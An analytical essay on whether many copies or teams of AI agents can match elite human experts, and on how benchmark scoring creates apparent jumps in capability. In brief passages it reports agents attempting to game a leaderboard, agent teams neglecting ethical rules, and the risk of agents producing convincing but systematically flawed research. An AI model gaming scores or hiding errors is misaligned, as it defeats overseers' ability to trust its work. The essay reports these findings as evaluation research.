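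Someone who pays for several models and takes a majority vote can get less accurate answers than the best model gives alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper's interpretation, that the group collectively "knows" the answer, seems too generous, because if the questions had four options each, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer about 98.7% of the time.

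### The best of 1,000 drafts

Most professional work is judged by how good it is, rather than as right or wrong. Suppose the quality of professionals' work follows a bell curve, and the quality of a model's drafts follows another with the same centre, so that its typical draft is as good as the median professional's. Suppose also that the drafts vary half as much in quality as the professionals' work, since copies of one model plausibly vary less than people with different training and experience.

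The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the centre. The model's standard deviation is half the human one, so its best draft is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the median professional, close to the top 5%.

| Drafts | Best draft, in human standard deviations above the median | Professionals still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 22% |
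| 100 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

The first ten drafts help a lot, but going from a thousand to a million improves the best draft by only 0.8 standard deviations. In an occupation with a million members, about 7,500 people would still be ahead of the best of a million drafts. To match the best person in the occupation, the model would need on the order of 10²² drafts. That figure is not a literal estimate, because a bell curve may be badly wrong so far from the centre, but it shows how slowly repetition closes the gap.

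The assumed spread in quality among the model's drafts matters more than the number of drafts. If the drafts varied as much as professionals do, the best of 1,000 would beat all but about one professional in 1,700. If they varied a quarter as much, about 21% of professionals would still beat it.

All these figures assume a judge who always recognises the best draft. With an imperfect judge, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the draft chosen from 1,000 is 0.8 standard deviations above the median, about what a perfect judge would get from ten drafts. At a correlation of zero, the judge is picking at random, so 1,000 drafts give no expected gain over one.

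A good human judge would also need a lot of time to choose among the drafts. In OpenAI's analysis of GDPval, experts spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a model's work. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 drafts of one assignment would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, while an expert could do the assignment in about seven hours.

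## Teams of AI agents and elite expertise

Copies of a model can divide up a problem, specialise and build on each other's results, as people in a laboratory or a company do. This looks like a more promising way to match the best experts than picking from a thousand drafts written separately, because groups of people regularly achieve things that none of their members could alone. But a group gets this benefit only if it can divide the work, and its members lose time and information each time they hand something over.

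### A country of geniuses

The best-known argument that many copies could outdo the best experts comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a future system that he calls "powerful AI" and sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument has four premises:

1. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can do whatever a person can do through a computer.
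2. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
3. The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some of them trained for particular jobs.
4. Many hard problems can be divided, so a larger and faster workforce will solve them sooner.

He relies on the last premise when he discusses biology, though it isn't part of his definition. He thinks hundreds of major discoveries are waiting to be made and that most of them don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

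Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought such a system might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. The essay describes AI as operating "hundreds of times faster" than people, but gives these imaginary people only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

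Amodei assumes that the AI has elite expertise. He doesn't claim that many ordinary professionals add up to a genius, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to a professional-level system. Such a system lacks elite expertise, and numbers, speed and teamwork would have to make up for that.

Amodei's own evidence suggests this would be difficult. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck. If he is right, adding a million average biologists might do little for the discoveries that matter most. But scientists who succeed once also get more money, better equipment and better students, which may partly explain why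 they succeed again. In that case, average biologists are more useful than his argument implies, and brilliant ones somewhat less so.

### What a million copies would supply

No current model satisfies the first premise. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but reviewers rejected both of the machine-learning papers that other recent agents wrote. Copying a model doesn't fill these gaps, because the copies start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Training some copies for particular jobs, as Amodei suggests, would make them more varied.

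The premise about numbers and speed is easier to accept. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760. At ten times human speed, a copy would do as much as 44 people, provided its work was as good as theirs and it never had to wait for anything. A million copies would then do the work of 44 million people.

The cost would be high but not absurd. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that one research agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At $4 an hour, a million agents running continuously would cost about $35 billion a year, not including experiments.

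### Why talent may not add up

Greater numbers might not make up for a lack of talent. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen argued that a few performers earn far more than rivals who are nearly as good partly because lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Hearing several mediocre singers in succession is not as good as hearing one great singer. Similarly, a patient will pay much more for a slightly better surgeon, because having three worse ones operate would not give the same result.

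The other part of Rosen's answer was that technology such as recording lets a great singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost, which shrinks the market for merely good singers. AI models are even easier to copy than songs, so a model with elite expertise is very valuable. But a million copies of a merely competent model still can't do the jobs that need a great worker.

How much this matters depends on the task. Ten people can dig a long ditch roughly ten times as fast as one person, but in the high jump they can clear only the height that the best of them can. An open problem is more like the high jump if it needs one idea that is beyond every member of the team.

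The usual reply is that organisations and sciences achieve what no single member could. For example, companies build hundreds of airliners every year, though no engineer could design and build one alone. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) attributes the huge growth in what societies can do over human history more to collective intelligence and coordination than to smarter individuals.

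The reply is correct, but an airliner is a favourable example because engineers can break it down into parts, specify how the parts must fit together, and test each one. A well-trained professional could handle most of the parts. Somebody still has to decide on the breakdown, and a poor decision can spoil everyone else's work.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case. Andrew Wiles worked mostly alone, but he relied on other people's results. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which gave Wiles a new way to attack it. Richard Taylor later helped him repair a gap in the proof. So this was a collective achievement too, but Ribet and Taylor were among the best mathematicians in the world, and finding a useful way to divide the problem itself took elite expertise.

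A team of copies of a professional-level AI could surpass the best individual expert on a problem if professionals can do every part and someone can identify the parts. Adding copies would help much less if even one essential part needed elite expertise. We usually can't tell in advance which kind of problem we have, because an idea that looks like a single leap may consist of many small steps.

### How much time division can save

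Even when every worker is good enough, some work has to happen in order. A researcher can't interpret an experiment before it has finished. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the corresponding argument about computers in 1967, and the formula based on it is now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided equally among *n* workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the speed-up over one worker is:

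1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and 90 of those days are work that others can share. With 1,000 workers, the shared part takes about two hours (0.09 days), but the other ten days remain. The whole project takes 10.09 days, so it goes about 9.9 times faster.

| Share of work that can be divided | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1,000,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
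| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 9.9 times | 10.0 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 91 times | 100 times |

Going from a thousand workers to a million hardly helps unless almost all of the work can be divided. The formula also overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the effort of dividing the work and combining the results.

Unlike Amdahl's workers, AI copies can also speed up the thinking that has to happen in sequence, but they can't make cells in a dish grow faster. Suppose the ten remaining days consist of five days of thinking and five of waiting for an experiment. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would finish the thinking in half a day but still wait five days for the experiment. The project would take about 5.5 days, which is 18 times faster than one person, and using a million copies wouldn't noticeably shorten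 it.

Amodei accepts this limit. He expects AI to speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, but doubts it could produce a century of progress in one year, because some experiments take time to run and depend on the results of earlier ones. He also lists problems that more thinking may not solve. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them.

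He replies that many discoveries can proceed side by side. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a team can finish one project of a given size, but a larger team can also start more projects. If 100 experiments don't depend on each other, 100 laboratories can run them in the time it takes to run one. This is a good reply for a field with many separate questions, though it doesn't help someone waiting for the answer to one of them.

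Extra researchers also bring diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work, compete for the same equipment and move on to less promising ideas. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one:

effective research input = *N*^λ

If the exponent λ is 0.5, a million copies supply 1,000 times the effective input of one copy, since 1,000 is the square root of a million. The millionth copy adds only about 0.05% as much as the first. If the exponent is 0.8, a million copies supply about 63,000 times one copy's input, and if it is 0.3, only about 63 times. Nobody has measured the exponent for large teams of AI researchers, so 0.5 is just an illustration.

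AI copies could do better than people here because they can read each other's results immediately and don't hide findings from rivals, but they could also do worse because copies of one model may all pursue the same idea. This formula also doesn't answer Rosen's objection, since a thousand times the effective input of a professional is still professional-level work.

### When teams of agents help

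Experiments on small teams of agents have produced both large gains and large losses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total number of steps, so a team couldn't do better just by working longer.

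They tried four ways of organising a team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without checking them. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned work and combined the results. In a decentralised team, every agent could talk to every other. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to each other. The table gives success rates averaged across models, with changes in relative terms.

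| Work | Single agent | Best type of team | Change with best type | Change with worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | About +57% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | About −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | About −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
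| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tests, but the main result is that their performance depended on the task. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting in Minecraft suited a single agent better because it is a short series of steps, in which the agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and makes the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were instantly available, so only the third agent did necessary work.

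Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a loose rule at best. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents were well above 45%, and centralised teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where single agents were below 45%. The statistical model behind the rule explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. The rule is also less discouraging than it sounds for reaching elite expertise, because the problems that matter there are the ones a single agent usually fails.

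The paper also gives independent teams an "error amplification" of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the text that the agents generated, rather than how many times more mistakes the teams made. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Having a coordinator check the work before it goes into the final answer is still useful, but the benefit is much smaller than the error amplification figures suggest.

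Teams of agents can outperform a single agent when they are given more computing power. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

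The team used far more computing to get this result. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Its teams of agents use about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's advantage may come from using more tokens. That is still a real advantage when there is more to read than a single agent has room for, because helpers can each read a different part.

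Anthropic's early agent teams also coordinated their work poorly. Agents started 50 helpers for simple questions and distracted each other with updates. When a lead agent asked vaguely for research on the semiconductor shortage, one helper investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced such failures by giving each helper a clear objective and boundaries. At the time, it considered most coding less suitable for teams than research, because the parts of a program depend on each other.

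Coordination gets harder as teams grow. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but a thousand form almost 500,000, too many for every agent to talk to every other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. Token counts don't measure quality, so this doesn't show that eight agents build the best application. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

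A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations. If each manager supervises ten agents, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. But a fact that one worker discovers may have to pass through six summaries before it reaches the top, and it could be lost unless someone along the way recognises that it matters.

Teams can also neglect rules that apply to the whole job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. Teams were better at achieving the business goals but followed the ethical rules less well. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem dropped rules that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. This is evidence that teams can outperform their members but can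 also do worse on responsibilities that no member was specifically assigned.

### A simulated panel of doctors

These experiments compare teams of agents with single agents and don't measure either against people. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has been cited as a team of AI doctors that beats human ones. Nori and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, and *Science* published the study in 2026. One model plays a panel of five doctors, who keep a list of possible diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check for mistakes.

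The 2025 version used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The person or AI making the diagnosis began with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions or order tests, each with a price. The human baseline was 21 doctors from the US and the UK, mostly in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on 56 of the cases without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI.

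| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Almost all of the lead over the doctors came from the model rather than the panel. The panel mainly helped by reducing the number of tests the model ordered, which cut costs by about 70% in its cheaper setting. In that setting, it added only 1.3 percentage points to o3's accuracy. In its most accurate setting, which ran several panels in parallel, it added about seven points.

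The doctors were also at an unusual disadvantage, because a family doctor who encounters a very rare disease would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Comparing a simulated panel with doctors working alone shows little about whether that panel could beat a real panel of specialists with their usual resources.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is more informative because the agents ran real experiments and shared what they learned. Their aim was to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip, and posted the result to a shared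 forum with a leaderboard.

An agent's score was based on what share of the gap its method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over several benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero. A separate test disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues then implemented the 30 ideas they collected. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

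The people had only one attempt and could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 methods. This difference matters a great deal because one failed benchmark can reduce a score to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero, and a researcher allowed to run even one experiment might have found and fixed the fault. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

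One of the published comparisons also makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. Anthropic's summary says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the human figure is the average of six researchers' ideas, while the AI figure averages the best methods from several runs. The summary also says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human method closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

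The study provides less evidence about teamwork than about having many attempts. To measure the value of sharing results, Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on flattery, and the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This suggests communication helped, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck. The agents were also not very diverse. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, the kind of duplication associated with diminishing returns. When two extra agents had to propose more novel methods, they scored as well or better on the benchmarks, but results on a separate safety audit were mixed.

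The result can fairly be described as a cheap team searching more methods than a person could. At $4 an hour, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, while six researchers working eight hours each cost $7,200. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field, who might have had more time and better ideas.

This kind of search also needs a score that is hard to game. The monitors found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the agents' runs, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in research with no such score, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A larger team might make that worse, because it would produce more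 work than anyone could check.

Good benchmark results don't always carry over to larger models either. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents in an earlier experiment outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Tokenfeed, an anonymous AI news site, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this in five days for $18,000, but that the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The August study's methods, however, still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on the safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

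### From 50 workflows to 30,000 agents

Software companies are already using much larger groups of agents. In the July 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, one engineer supervised about 50 parallel workflows. A rewrite suits this arrangement especially well because the old program shows what the new one should do, many files can be converted separately, and automated tests can catch many of the mistakes. Anthropic's 2025 warning that coding rarely suited teams of agents may therefore be out of date, at least for work of this kind.

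The rewrite is good evidence that one person can direct work that would normally need a team. It is weaker evidence about elite expertise, because much of the difficult thinking was already in the original program and the engineer could step in when the agents went wrong. There is also no control group, because companies don't pay a second team to do the same rewrite without AI.

A large effect would be more likely to show up in Anthropic's own research, since the company has early access to its models and strong reason to use them. In September 2026, it reported running about 30,000 agents at once but said it had not seen a sustained doubling of research speed that it could attribute to AI.

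The agents could still have achieved a lot, since a lasting speed-up of 50% would fit the report and be very valuable. It would also be consistent with Amodei's claim in January that AI was already "substantially accelerating" the company's progress. The finding doesn't refute his argument about a country of geniuses either, because 30,000 is far fewer than millions and today's agents are not better than Nobel Prize winners at most things. Many of the agents may also have been doing routine tasks rather than research.

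The number of agents is a poor measure of how much they contribute. Suppose a company has 2,000 human researchers, and its research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling that speed would take four times as many researchers, or the equivalent of 6,000 more. If adding 30,000 agents doesn't double the speed, each agent contributes less than a fifth as much as a human researcher on average.

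Agents that are very good at their part of the work could also spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on, or for a person to decide what to try next and check the results. If people still have to do half the work on each project, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two, however many agents handle the other half.

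## What counts as a jump in capability

Better models might supply elite expertise even if more copies of today's models can't. Models could improve gradually, or one release could be far ahead of everything before it, which is what people usually mean by a jump. But they use the word for three different events. A model can improve much more than we would have expected from past progress. It can improve sharply on one test while improving at the usual pace elsewhere. Or it can cross a threshold with large consequences, such as becoming cheaper than the people who do the work.

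Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a freelance job costs $200, and the cost of having an AI do it just as well falls by $10 a month. Clients who care only about price will switch in the month when the cost falls from $205 to $195, even though the trend hasn't changed. A model could also become ten times better overnight at a game that nobody is paid to play.

### Measuring a break in years

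A common way to size a break from a trend comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* asks how many years of past progress would have been needed to produce the same improvement:

size of break in years = (new value − value the old trend predicts) / old rate of progress per year

For example, if the top speed of trains had been rising by 2 km/h a year and a new train was 60 km/h faster than the trend predicted, the break would equal 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Discover reports that they increased the effectiveness of explosives by as much as about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

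Breaks of that kind are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked at 37 technological trends and lists ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. These counts probably overstate how common breaks are, because the project searched for them and paid people who suggested examples. AI Impacts is not convinced by any argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to have a large break, but it considers the question open.

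The method has two weaknesses when we apply it to AI. Someone has to decide how to extrapolate the old trend, which can change the answer a lot. Also, AI already improves so quickly that a break of five months can be a big change in what a model can do.

### How scoring can create a leap

Suppose a project has 30 independent requirements, and a client will accept the work only if it meets all of them. If a system meets each requirement 90% of the time, it will complete about 4% of projects (0.9³⁰). If it improves to 97%, it will complete about 40%.

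| Success on each requirement | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |

Going from 80% to 85% adds less than one completed project in 100, while going from 90% to 95% adds about 17. Someone who saw only the last column would think the system had been useless for years and then suddenly learned to do the job.

The curve is less steep if failures occur together. In the extreme case, where a system either meets all 30 requirements or misses all 30, its completion rate would rise only from 90% to 97%. Real projects are somewhere in between, so an all-or-nothing score will usually exaggerate how sudden an improvement was. We can't say by how much without seeing the results for individual requirements.

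### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about the same effect in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply once the model reached about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If abilities really appear like this, a developer could train a larger model and be surprised by what it can do.

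Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. A sum with a five-digit answer is wrong if any digit is wrong, so a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets the sum right with a probability of about *p*⁵. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, accuracy rose smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, they also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement.

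Later work showed that scoring explains only part of these jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option. So a developer may know that a larger model will predict text better and still not know when it will pass a given exam.

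### A break that scoring doesn't explain

The best-documented break in recent AI progress came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were first released by OpenAI in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

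One of the three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year with them. On the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the new trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to nine months of progress at the old rate.

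The faster pace contributed more than the initial jump. If the best models had kept improving at the old rate, they would have reached about 144 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That gap equals almost three years of progress at the old rate, and measuring the break only on the first day would have missed most of it.

The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

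### Clients buy finished projects

A leap that comes from scoring can still matter to someone who pays for the work. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200, or first try an AI, which costs $50 including the time she spends checking the result. If the AI fails, she hires the freelancer anyway. With *p* as the chance that the AI succeeds, trying it first costs her on average:

$50 + (1 − *p*) × $200

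When the AI completes 4% of projects, this comes to $242, so she shouldn't try it. At 40% it comes to $170, and she should try the AI every time. The two options cost the same at 25%. If each project has 30 requirements, the AI reaches that rate when it meets each requirement about 95.5% of the time. The client's best choice changes at that point even though nothing special happens to the model, so the leap is a mirage as a description of the model but has a real effect on her budget.

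Partial credit can mislead in the opposite direction. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

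### The Remote Labor Index in log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for measuring gains in capability, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100% and tends to change slowly near both ends. This applies even to gains that look like obvious jumps, such as the rise in the record on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects in about a year.

Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a score from 2.5% to 6.5%, or from 50% to 73%. If a model's ability rises steadily and each project has a fixed difficulty, progress should look roughly steady in log-odds. Epoch AI's mathematics index relies on the same idea.

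| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 | |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | −1.7 | 2.0 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.4 | 1.3 |

The first gain took about eight and a half months and the second about four, so the pace rose from about 0.23 to 0.33 units a month. The gains are the same to one decimal place if the provisional July score of 16.1% is used. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed every project evaluators had not yet judged.

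We can now apply AI Impacts' method to the November result by extending the trend from October to July for another four months. The size we get for the result depends heavily on the scale we use to extend the trend.

| Scale on which progress is assumed to be steady | Predicted score in November | How far ahead 41.3% is |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22% | 12 months |
| Log-odds | 32% | 7 weeks |
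| Doublings | 38% | 2 weeks |

So the same result is anywhere from two weeks to a year ahead of the trend, depending on the scale. The data can't show which scale is right, because a straight line fits two points on any of them. Percentage points are the hardest to defend, since that trend also implies scores below zero a few months before the index began. A break of seven weeks would be tiny by AI Impacts' standards.

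Even the faster pace is uncertain. The first score consisted of only six successful projects, so the gain up to July could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 units. The later gain could have been from 0.9 to 1.8. These ranges are wide enough for the monthly rate to have stayed the same or fallen.

The Center for AI Safety changed its harness, giving agents more generous test conditions. If that change produced half of the gain up to July, the models themselves improved by only about one unit in that period. At that rate, the November gain of 1.3 would represent about 11 months of progress in models, made in four months. This would make the July result less impressive and the November result more so, provided the conditions stayed the same after July. They may have changed, however. Although agents still had up to 24 hours, Fable 5.2 is cheaper to run than its predecessor, so the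 same budget would buy more work.

We can also ask whether the model that set the record improved as much on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of its scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The table compares some of them with the best earlier Claude score on each test.

| Test | Best earlier Claude | Fable 5.2 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 41.3% | +1.0 |
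| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 81% | 90% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench | 42.5% | 51.4% | +0.4 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66.4% | 67.6% | +0.1 |
| PhysicianBench | 68% | 64% | −0.2 |
| ProgramBench | 91.2% | 85.6% | −0.6 |

The gain on the Remote Labor Index is the largest of these. The new model did worse on two tests, although Anthropic attributed the drop on PhysicianBench to noise. Mowshowitz attributes the improvement on AutomationBench mostly to spending more. Together, the results look like a jump on one test and smaller gains on several others. The Remote Labor Index is an important test, and Mowshowitz thinks that result alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can do things that were previously impossible. But it is not evidence that the model suddenly got better at professional work in general, since its score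 on legal tasks barely moved.

### Other measures over the same months

Progress was much steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 14 for the trend.

Fable 5.2 is the largest departure from the trend so far. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. The trend predicted about 168 by then, which put Fable 5.2 roughly five months ahead. Its score was still just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record, which had an upper end of about 174. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, five days before Anthropic released the model, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

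An index like this is good at detecting general progress, but an average over dozens of benchmarks can hide a large gain in one field. This matters for Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at hacking caused alarm in spring 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about large language models, argued that the model was close to the existing trend. Epoch AI's September data has no score for Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 is close to the trend line, which makes his view plausible as a claim about general ability.

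AI's progress at hacking may have sped up. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were above that trend. At that rate, a model that can complete tasks twice as long as predicted is eight months ahead. Even if Marcus is right about the overall trend, he could be wrong to reassure someone who runs a hospital's computer network.

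The most dramatic leap was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. These are the best scores in the standard harness:

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.3 |

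In log-odds, OpenAI's Astra only kept up the pace that models had set since March, although Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model a "meaningful step change" at its launch (quoted by OpenAI). That pace, about one unit a month, was already extremely fast.

Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. Under ARC Prize's launch rules, an agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level, so halving its moves could quadruple its score. The baseline comes from members of the general public, not professionals.

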